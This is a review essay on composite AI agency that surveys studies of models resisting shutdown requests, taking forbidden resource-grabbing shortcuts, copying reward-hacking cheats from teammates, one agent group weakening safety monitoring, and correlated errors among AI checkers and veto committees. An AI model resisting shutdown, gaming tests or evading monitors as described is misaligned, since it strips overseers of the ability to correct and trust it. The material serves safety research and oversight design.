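A single maximizer with the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far models' errors do so. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that says 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have an average squared error of 4, but only the first errs in the same direction every time. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the average squared error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first model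 and 1 for the second.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the result. A model's longer attempts at the same science question were much less consistent than its shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

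Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

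Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their measurements only partly support this conclusion. Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model becomes more reliable. For example, if squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, total error drops from 10 to 2, but variance's share rises from 20 to 50 percent. A model can also make varied mistakes while pursuing a single goal, just as a chess player who always wants to win still loses in different ways.

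The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that training had rewarded the models for roughly the right things. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. Combining attempts can also reduce inconsistency. Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to about a tenth without changing the bias, so a group of inconsistent attempts can act more like one consistent agent than any single attempt does. An agent acting in the world often cannot do this, because it cannot undo its first attempt.

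### Shortcuts at work

Even an agent without a consistent long-term goal might seek resources or avoid shutdown to finish its current task. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often this happens in ordinary-looking office and engineering work. Ten models did seven tasks, such as submitting a computing job before a deadline, three times under each of eight conditions. Every task had an official procedure and a shortcut, and the shortcut usually involved taking extra resources or interfering with a control.

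The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. That includes some runs in which the rules allowed it. The rates varied a great deal with the conditions:

| Condition | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut useful but forbidden, official procedure available | 1.9% |
| Same, but the task is critical | 1.9% |
| Same, but the rules are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut useful and permitted | 8.1% |
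| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut useful but forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

The models' use of the shortcut depended on whether it would help and whether they had another way to finish, as instrumental convergence would suggest. It did not depend on being told that the stakes were higher. In most of the cases the researchers confirmed from transcripts, the model had tried the official procedure first. The researchers found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users' intentions.

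Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models and a blocked procedure, a reminder of the rules reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4. A strong, general drive for resources would probably not vary so much between models or weaken so much after a reminder.

### Requests to shut down

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose results Thorstad reviews, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok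 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent only when it was told that shutdown had priority over every other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argue that the models resisted shutdown because it was unclear which of two conflicting instructions mattered more. The user had asked them to finish the problems, and shutdown would prevent that. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made the priority clear and explained how to comply, resistance disappeared in all three models they tested. There was still none when they added that a newer system would replace the model.

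Their explanation counts against a strong wish to survive for its own sake, but it is compatible with instrumental convergence, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is treating its continued operation as a means to an end. Safety depends on whether instructions can reliably override that reasoning, including in situations the instructions don't mention. Thorstad adds that the experiment covered a single task in which resistance did no significant harm.

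*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer method that covers many more situations. It inserts a shutdown request into the record of a task already under way and tests how a model responds. The model can check a digital signature to confirm that the request comes from its operator. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the models failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on software repairs, 3.6 percent on command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark, and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers.

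The researchers also ran tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid an unauthorized request in the data that a model was reading. In those last tests, stopping was the mistake. The results for the command-line tasks were:

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Wrongly stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
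| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be doubt about who sent the request. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it could not check and none of those it could. But doubt does not explain all of the resistance, because 61 percent of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions came after the model had confirmed the signature. A common reason models gave was that the task came first.

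The most capable models did not resist most here, as they did in Schlatter's tests. With the signature check, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3 percent of tests in each of the three settings. These low rates are encouraging for shutdown requests during ordinary work, but they do not show how the models reach their decisions. A committee whose members all wanted the task finished could ignore a request just as a single maximizer could.

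Biyani and colleagues note that they tested only goals given to models in their instructions. A model that acquired a different goal in training might resist more. Their method also measures only what a model does after it receives a request, so an AI that persuaded its operators never to send one would get a perfect score. The DReST experiments let language models influence when shutdown happened, but only by choosing among written options.

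## Studies of AI systems checking one another

A veto protects people only if some member of the committee recognizes a bad action and keeps objecting. The closest evidence on whether AIs do this comes from groups of separate models that check one another's work, not from the parts of a single agent. Parts of one agent might share more blind spots than separate models do, because the same training could shape all of them.

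### What another checker adds

Suppose three checkers each miss 10 percent of the faults in an AI's plans, and any of them can block a plan. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1 percent of faults (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they tend to miss the same faults, that figure can rise to nearly 10 percent, which is hardly better than using one checker.

Most real cases lie in between. If two checkers each miss a fraction *p* of faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

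$$P(\text{both miss})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

With *p* at 10 percent and a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5 percent of faults, compared with 1 percent if they were independent.

In groups of three or more checkers, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail together. Three checkers could each miss 10 percent of faults, with no correlation between any two of them. If the third always failed when the other two did, all three would miss the same 1 percent of faults, ten times the rate expected if they all failed independently. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and tests it on 67 models. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 percent, which is about 2.5 times what a standard statistical model predicts from their pairwise correlations. No model could have supplied the right answer to those problems,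 although one that had made a different mistake could still have objected to another's.

### How similar models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The rate was 60 percent across 71 models on one leaderboard, where random guessing among the wrong options would give 33 percent, and 42 percent across 349 models on another, where guessing would give 13 percent. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When one model graded others, it usually overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes.

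Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a similarity score:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

If two independent models are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions, they would both be right on 81 percent and both be wrong on 1 percent, so they would agree on 82 percent. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 91 percent, their score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version of the score also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

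Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups had higher similarity scores. In a separate test, nine AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. These correlations do not prove that making models less alike would make them better judges.

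Newer models still share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers people had marked as better. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time on a general test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. To express this as a number of independent judges, the researchers divide the number of judges *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the average correlation. For these three, that gives 3/2.12, or about 1.4. The number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, not how accurate the majority will be:

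| Judges | Equivalent independent judges, general test | Majority accuracy, general test | Majority accuracy, safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

Adding the weaker models supplied independent evidence, but it improved on the best small group only in the safety comparisons. Designers who choose committee members for their accuracy may therefore get models that fail on the same cases, but choosing them for their differences may bring in poor judges.

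### Looking for members that err differently

Using models from different companies does not reliably produce different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the mistakes of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Checkers differed most when one tended to withhold a verdict and the other tended to give one.

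Using a different model still seems to help more than giving the same model different instructions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured the overlap between two reviews as the share of all the problems they found that appeared in both. The overlap averaged 15 percent for reviews by different models and 23 percent for reviews by one model with different prompts.

The closest evidence to a committee inside one AI comes from models that check their own answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on checking answers to questions about medical images. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a checker that accepts 20 percent of other models' errors would accept 37 to 68 percent of its own.

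One model can still usefully fill several roles. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) gave smaller models several prompts, each covering a narrower part of checking a proof. Combining the results brought some of them up to the level of frontier models. The gain came from directing attention to different kinds of fault, which designers could also do with subagents. However, it does not show that the checks failed independently.

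Vetoes can also use differences between models that a majority vote wastes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. If each model vetoed any answer that differed from its own, a wrong answer could get through on at most 1.6 percent of questions, but the group would also withhold a correct answer whenever a single model was mistaken. The arithmetic of large veto committees showed the same trade-off between safety and usefulness, and the models' shared errors resemble those that limited ensembles of reward models.

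### Cheating that spreads through a team

Even a member that recognizes a bad action may stop objecting once it sees others get away with it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

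In most experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, often with a label saying whether the system had accepted it. These results are for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and come from several experiments:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, then a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
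| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

Rejecting a cheat gave only limited protection. The AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. In other experiments, most agents copied a cheat even when the record said it had been rejected. One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission, since they often mentioned acceptance in their reasoning. Another, compatible explanation is that the record shows agents a method that works, whatever its label.

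Cheating also spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled code from six others. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, cheating did carry over to a new problem within one conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39 against 32 percent.

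No agent had to offer another anything in return for abandoning the rule, unlike the subagents that trade away their vetoes by contract. But a committee member with a veto is more like the reviewer than like these agents, which were doing the work. The reviewer was also GPT-5.6-Luna, and it rejected nearly every cheat, so a model that readily copies cheating can still recognize it when it is the reviewer.

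Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only that model, most began with a planted cheat, and every task involved a single faulty test. Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found nearly the opposite ranking with earlier versions and a different kind of cheat. After seeing three to ten examples from a small model that had learned to cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in 52 to 85 percent of its submissions, and GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1 percent. But GPT-5.5 cheated in up to 30 percent of cases when it retried a task it had failed. A model's resistance to cheating in one setting is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance in another.

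Hu and colleagues also derive a condition for cheating to spread from a small beginning. Suppose each agent looks at *k* earlier submissions that passed the tests, θ is the chance that it cheats successfully after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and *u* is its chance of solving the problem honestly when it sees none. The share of cheats then grows if

$$\frac{k\theta}{u}>1$$

With five examples, a θ of 10 percent and a *u* of 40 percent, the ratio is 1.25, so cheating spreads. If the agent can solve 80 percent of problems honestly, the ratio falls to 0.625 and honest solutions crowd out the cheating until it disappears. A checker that blocked 90 percent of cheats and 10 percent of honest solutions from the shared pool would lower the first ratio from 1.25 to about 0.14. The checker must hide rejected work from the agents, since Vaid's agents copied cheats they knew a reviewer had rejected.

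Oversight has also failed outside such experiments. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had found agents weakening its safety monitoring. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of agents that spread exploits among themselves, with no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop it.

### Checkers that can block an action

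When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents in Vaid's study cheated when there was no warning, 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings did much less once the system had accepted a cheat. This favours vetoing an action before it is approved or taken, rather than complaining afterwards.

Hu and colleagues had a separate model accept or reject code before delivery. These verifiers blocked most cheats, but even those that let through almost no cheats rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers also became more lenient when told that the code had passed its tests. Designers could therefore hide other members' verdicts from each checker until it has given its own.

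*Heterogeneous Agent Cohorts for Safe Open-Ended Exploration with Runtime Constraint Memory* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a group made up of GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model and a Claude model that could block the group's actions. The group carried out no harmful actions in 1,000 test episodes, completed 88.5 percent of harmless tasks and had a false-blocking rate of 4.8 percent. If the episodes were independent, the true rate of harmful actions was probably below 0.3 percent. The study tested the mix of models and the blocking power together, so the contribution of each is unknown. All three models date from 2024.

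A harder test lets an attacker take over one of the agents. In *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026), one AI repeatedly redesigns a team while another rewrites a member's instructions to make it cause harm. In one case, the designer added a safety agent to filter the planner's orders, and attacks on the planner stopped working. Across six environments, the resulting teams were much safer under attack and did their ordinary work about as well as teams designed only for performance. The attacks usually corrupted a single agent, so the tests do not cover a blind spot every member shares.

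Requiring everyone's agreement is more fragile. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested whether groups of small Qwen models could settle on a number when none of them had a reason to prefer any particular one. Larger groups agreed more slowly and less often, and a single disruptive agent was enough to make agreement collapse. Agreement could be even harder for members that care about the outcome, and a veto committee that cannot agree is left with its default.

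## How researchers judge the program

Tests on current models cannot settle whether far more capable AIs will be coalitions or single maximizers, so anyone deciding whether these theories deserve more work has to rely partly on researchers' judgment. Most people who find the theories promising also work on them, and some critics work on rival theories. A researcher's view therefore deserves more weight if the researcher gives reasons that others can check, or has changed position because of an argument.

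### Parts that do not share concepts

The most fundamental part of Ngo's research is the search for a scale-free theory of agency, which would describe drives, people and countries in the same terms. Ngo sees two gaps in the standard model, the expected utility maximizer. It keeps beliefs and goals separate, but real agents build both out of the same concepts, so learning a new concept can change both at once. Real agents also act on habits learned by trial and error, often without knowing why those habits work.

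Ngo mainly argues that no single set of concepts will serve a realistic agent everywhere. Suppose one part of an AI produces an intricate plan for merging two companies, and another part contains only rules of thumb about how such plans go wrong. The second part can't find the faulty step because it can't interpret the plan's terms, but it can still flag the plan as likely to fail. Ngo expects that forcing both parts into one model would lose some of the information in each, much as a merged political party neglects issues that one of its old factions cared about.

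A good enough planner would not need such warnings. The chess program Stockfish calculates far enough ahead to reliably choose good moves that go against human intuition. Ngo accepts that coalitions and ideal maximizers become alike at that level. But Ngo thinks that planning real events as precisely as Stockfish plans chess games is well beyond what people usually call superintelligence, and therefore expects even strongly superhuman agents to be better described as coalitions than as ideal maximizers.

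This argument supports keeping several models of the world better than it supports keeping several sets of goals. Both parts of the AI might want the merger to succeed and disagree only about whether it will. Ngo's point that agents build goals out of concepts begins to link models to goals, but someone still has to show that parts with different concepts end up wanting different things.

Ngo used to think little of agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, and included it in an AI safety course only as a compromise. Ngo became more optimistic after starting to see the field as a study of how idealized agents interact, not only of agents with unlimited computing power. This change came from developing coalitional agency rather than from an outside result, so it adds little independent support for the program.

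### The mathematics that Kulveit thinks is missing

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit makes the stronger claim that the lack of a good formalism for agents made of agents is a critical gap in AI safety. Kulveit compares this to the time before game theory, when soldiers, gamblers and moralists each understood something about conflict and cooperation, but few people thought mathematics could help. Kulveit sees similarly scattered knowledge today about companies, states and minds.

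One use would be to describe how an AI's values develop. Training might produce an AI that behaves like several smaller ones, with one tracking helpfulness and another harmlessness, and the AI might help prepare the data for its own further training. Kulveit wants a theory that can describe which of the resulting changes would be fair to the parts, and even how the whole could be kind to its parts, as opposed to an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses some of them.

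Kulveit has no satisfactory definition of when a group becomes an agent. The working test is whether treating the group as having beliefs and goals helps to predict its behaviour. A company usually passes and a random crowd usually fails.

A reviewer of the essay agreed that this question needs an answer, but was not fully convinced that hierarchy matters so much and thought a theory of single agents should come first. The reviewer also sketched a stricter test, under which a choice shows intent if some beliefs and some utility function would make it the single best choice. For example, two agents might each be able to choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. If both toss, each may have a reason, such as fear that the other will anticipate a definite choice. But the pair shows no joint intent, because tossing both coins only randomizes among the four combinations of heads and tails,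 and no utility function ranks a mixture above every outcome in it.

Some of the groups that interest Garrabrant, such as the two people who prefer to toss a coin for an indivisible prize, would not count as agents under that test. The test assumes the axiom that Garrabrant rejects, so researchers have to settle that dispute before they can agree on what a composite agent is.

Showing that an existing formalism is already adequate would refute Kulveit's claim. Kulveit's preferred candidate is active inference, a theory from neuroscience that represents goals as a kind of belief. In this theory, an agent has a goal when changing the world to fit a belief is easier for it than giving up the belief.

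### Theorems about groups in which everyone gains

Active inference is also a starting point for *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which Su Hyeong Lee and Risi Kondor wrote with Ngo. It appeared in 2025 and is in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper treats an agent's probabilities as both its predictions and its preferences. It measures welfare by average log-probability, which developers also train language models to maximize on their training text.

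Suppose two members of a composite agent are choosing dinner. Both like Thai food best, but they disagree about pizza and sushi. The table compares an equally weighted logarithmic pool, rescaled to add up to 100 percent, with an ordinary average:

| | Thai | Pizza | Sushi | Average score of each member concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member alone | 80% | 19% | 1% | −0.54 |
| Second member alone | 80% | 1% | 19% | −0.54 |
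| Logarithmic pool | 90.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% | −0.51 |
| Ordinary average | 80% | 10% | 10% | −0.81 |

Both members lose under the ordinary average but gain under the logarithmic pool, because each one's strong dislike of the other's second choice shifts probability to the meal they both like best. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that logarithmic pooling allows groups in which every member strictly gains whenever there are at least three outcomes, and that ordinary averaging never does. Averaging amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide, so this result also bears on Wyeth's suggestion that a coalition could draw lots for a leader.

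If a composite agent can be divided into members who all gain, so can any agent with similar enough probabilities. But splitting an agent into slight variations of itself never benefits all of them, so the members have to differ substantially.

Another theorem shows that any set of positive probabilities can be split into any number of distinct subagents whose pooled probabilities match the original. The fact that a neural network can be described as a coalition is therefore no evidence that it works like one. The measure of welfare is also debatable, because a weather model that assigns rain an 80 percent probability would count as better off if it rained every day.

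The paper's most practical claim concerns the Waluigi effect, named after the villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. The effect is that training a language model to behave well can make it easier for users to bring out the opposite behaviour. In the paper's model, a network is a weighted pool of personas. If developers increase the weight of a good persona, *H*, but allow only a small change in the network's overall behaviour, something has to offset the increase. Under certain conditions, and ignoring a small error term, the weight of an opposed persona, *W*, must rise by at least

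$$\Delta\beta_W\ \ge\ \frac{\delta\,\lVert v_H\rVert^2-\varepsilon\,\lVert v_H\rVert}{|\langle v_W,v_H\rangle|}$$

Here δ is the increase in the good persona's weight, ε is the largest overall change allowed, ‖*v*<sub>H</sub>‖ is the strength of the good persona's pull, and the denominator is how strongly the unwanted persona pulls against it. With a δ of 0.1, an ε of 0.04, a strength of 1 and a denominator of 0.5, the unwanted persona's weight rises by at least 0.12. If developers raise ε to 0.1, this minimum falls to zero.

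This bound assumes that no persona pulling in the same direction as the good one loses influence. If such personas could lose influence, the network could keep its old behaviour by reducing their weights instead of strengthening an opposing persona. Because the weights must add up to one, a persona that pulls neither way would have to lose 0.22 in weight in the example. The theorem therefore identifies one way the Waluigi effect could happen, but does not show that good behaviour always strengthens its opposite.

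A further theorem shows that, within a fixed limit on overall change, drawing out the unwanted persona and then suppressing it can reduce the chance of a bad outcome more than only reinforcing the good persona. The result holds for small changes and does not count any harm the unwanted persona might do while developers draw it out.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) describes a somewhat similar method called inoculation prompting. Developers ask a model for mild misbehaviour during training so that it will not become more inclined to misbehave in general. The resemblance is encouraging but does not test the theorem. Lee, Kondor and Ngo present their analysis as a theoretical baseline, and say that the personas need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained network.

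### Wyeth's objections

Wyeth's standard of comparison is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but an approximation called MC-AIXI-CTW has learned a wide variety of games from scratch. It has no subagents, and its beliefs are clearly separate from its reward signal. Simple chess engines have no subagents either, so useful agents do not have to be coalitions.

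Wyeth also points out that if every agent consists of smaller agents, the division never ends. Ngo answers that it stops at parts whose jobs are so simple that they never need new concepts. One such part might get a utility of 1 for picking up a cup in the next second, 0 for failing and −10 for knocking it over, and Ngo is willing to call it a utility maximizer. This answer limits the claim about smaller agents to agents that have to invent concepts, so success at games with fixed rules does not test it.

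Even where subagents exist, Wyeth expects them to lose their independence. The Portuguese man o' war, which resembles a jellyfish, is a colony of small organisms. Some keep it afloat while others sting, digest or reproduce, and they work together so closely that the colony behaves like one animal. Wyeth thinks optimization would make the parts of a capable AI work as one machine in the same way. On this view, an agent might keep several incompatible models of the world but would gain nothing from conflict between them.

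Ngo did not discuss the biological examples, saying that his and Wyeth's intuitions were too far apart to settle the matter in writing. The man o' war is an easy case for Wyeth because its members all grow from one fertilized egg and have almost no conflicting interests. It is a better comparison for an AI whose parts all learn from one reward than for an AI that serves several people.

Wyeth's most testable argument is that the best learning systems do not look like coalitions. Developers do not build top game-playing agents by combining ten agents, and Wyeth doubts that mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of input to a few specialized parts of a network, are worthwhile. The last example is weak, because DeepSeek and Moonshot AI build leading open models this way. But these models do not support Ngo's view much either, since developers train the experts together on one objective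 and the experts have no goals of their own to bargain over. A leading system whose parts did bargain would be stronger evidence against Wyeth.

After later talking to Ngo and the researcher Abram Demski, and reading a thesis by Tom Sterkenburg, Wyeth partly changed position and became increasingly convinced that Bayesianism is not a complete theory of intelligence. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts its belief towards those that fit the evidence. The usual guarantees for this method assume that one of the hypotheses is true, but an agent that is a small part of the universe may be unable to represent any hypothesis that describes the whole.

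Wyeth now sees Bayesian learning as one of several principled ways to combine expert advice, and sees advantages in methods whose experts each cover only part of the world. This brings Wyeth closer to Ngo on beliefs, but Wyeth is still not convinced that coalitions are the right direction for goals.

### One theory for every scale

Several readers of Ngo's proposal doubted that a theory general enough to fit every scale could predict what people care about. One suggested, as a rough rule, that agents cooperate on the scale at which they succeed or fail together. Ants in a colony mostly cooperate because they survive or die as a colony, and a company can make ten-year investments if no competitor could bankrupt it within ten years. But the rule does not explain how millions of people can build a country that starts a space programme. Explaining that seems to require facts specific to human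 minds.

Another reader argued that some scales are special. Evolution gives the parts of one body a strong reason to cooperate, because they pass on their genes together or not at all, whereas separate people compete as well as cooperate. Small groups in which everyone knows each other also work differently from large bureaucracies. Developers usually train a language model as a single unit, so the scale of the whole model may be special too.

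A third reader thought that theories of agency are flexible enough to explain almost anything, and that detailed versions of active inference are nearly equivalent to expected utility maximization. The theorem that any probabilities can be split into subagents illustrates the problem. To answer this objection, the theory's supporters would need to predict something at one scale that a theory designed for that scale had missed.

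### How the authors rate their own work

When a reader praised the solid theoretical grounding of *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant replied that it did not have much and described it as a collection of related concepts. Garrabrant had been delaying publication to develop the theory behind them, but gave up on that and posted what there was because other people wanted guidance after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

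Ngo introduced his proposal for a scale-free theory as a set of half-formed ideas, parts of which might not make sense yet. He told Wyeth that coalitional agency needed much more mathematical structure to become a meaningful theory. His theorems with Lee and Kondor supply some of that structure, but they take the pooling rule as given. They do not show which coalitional structure subagents would settle on if they bargained over it, a question Ngo had raised with Wyeth.

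Wentworth and Lorell were blunter about Wentworth's earlier belief that veto committees would last, writing "so much for that idea". They no longer expected such committees to remain stable by themselves, but a year later they still proposed one for the shutdown problem. Their retraction therefore counts more against predicting that AIs will be committees than against trying to build one.

### Staff and money

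Few people work on these questions. *Aligning what?*, an entry in Arb Research's review, estimates that the equivalent of 5 to 10 full-time researchers work in a group that includes Ngo, Kulveit, the entrepreneur Emmett Shear and several organisations. The group studies markets, cultures and institutions that use AI as well as subagents, but the entry does not name Garrabrant, Wentworth or Thornley. It lists seven outputs, including Ngo's and Kulveit's essays and an interview with Shear.

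Arb Research's estimate is rough, because it spent only about two hours on each entry, used public information and does not claim expertise in most of the topics. In the same review, it estimates that more than 500 full-time researchers work on adjusting models' outputs through ordinary training, at least 50 times its estimate for this program. That difference is too large to be an artefact of the rough method.

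General funding for alignment has grown. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced 60 grants from The Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that drew more than 800 applications and pays researchers up to £1 million each. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, which took applications until August 2026, covers related questions such as how agency can emerge among several AIs. Neither fund is specifically for agent foundations.

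Researchers who want funding have to explain their work to outsiders, and Kulveit lists "incomprehensibility to funders" among the disadvantages of having moved so far from mainstream AI safety. Small teams can still produce results. Lee worked on the theorems as a fellow of MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, and Ngo had no institutional affiliation. But because so few people are involved, slow progress is weak evidence that the ideas are wrong.

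### Facts, methods and deadlines

Some disagreements are about facts. Ngo plans to finish the theory, search neural networks for the patterns of interaction it predicts, and use them to explain and monitor AIs' behaviour. If the main subagents accounted for 80 percent of the variation in an AI's choices, and their own subagents for 80 percent of the rest, the two levels would account for 96 percent. One sceptic expects current networks to be too messy to have such a structure. Another researcher replied that if powerful agents do converge on one, traces should already be visible in today's language models. A careful search that found none would therefore count against Ngo's theory.

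Whether AIs will be able to verify one another's goals is also a factual question. A critic argued that two merging AIs would do best to become a single maximizer that serves them both. Ngo compared this to a marriage in which one spouse makes every decision in the interests of both. That could be very efficient, but the other spouse couldn't be sure it would continue, so each keeps some power. Somebody suggested that AIs could avoid the problem by jointly building a successor and checking its code. Ngo thinks this works only if the successor's goals are written explicitly in its code, which is not the case for a neural network. If AIs learn to read each other's goals reliably, they will have less reason to remain coalitions.

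Other disagreements are about method. *We are confused about agency*, an essay from early 2026, defends a position close to Wyeth's. It argues that expected utility works well for ideal agents, but finds no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. It suggests that agency may instead resemble biological life, with a few general principles and many different mechanisms. Ngo replied that the standard theory's failures are clues to a better one, as anomalies in physics were before Einstein, and that researchers should follow the clearest clues. He accepted that this argument assumes a clean theory exists. Nobody can prove that in advance, so researchers are partly betting on whether agency has such a theory.

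People who agreed on all of this could still want different things from alignment research in the next few years. The essay's author sees AI safety as an engineering problem, like landing on the moon, and would start with narrower questions, such as how one system can reliably let another correct it. One respondent thought the field was at an earlier stage, closer to having just discovered the basic equation of rocket flight. A reader of Ngo's proposal wanted theories that help developers build AIs with stable goals, and worried that conflict between subagents would make that stability harder to guarantee.

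Ngo would pursue a scale-free theory even if he didn't expect it to help find subagents in neural networks, because he believes fundamental knowledge tends to be useful. Wentworth also wants to work out the core theory of agency before applying it, and thinks anyone who tries to apply it directly to language models is probably confused.

The value of that patience depends on how much time there is. Arb Research lists dates that leaders of AI companies have given for fully automated AI research, the earliest being mid-2027. Anyone who believes such dates has reason to favour methods that developers can already test, such as DReST and consensus sampling, over a theory whose first stage is unfinished. Someone who expects decades of further work, or expects AIs to do much of the theoretical research, has more reason to fund the theory now.
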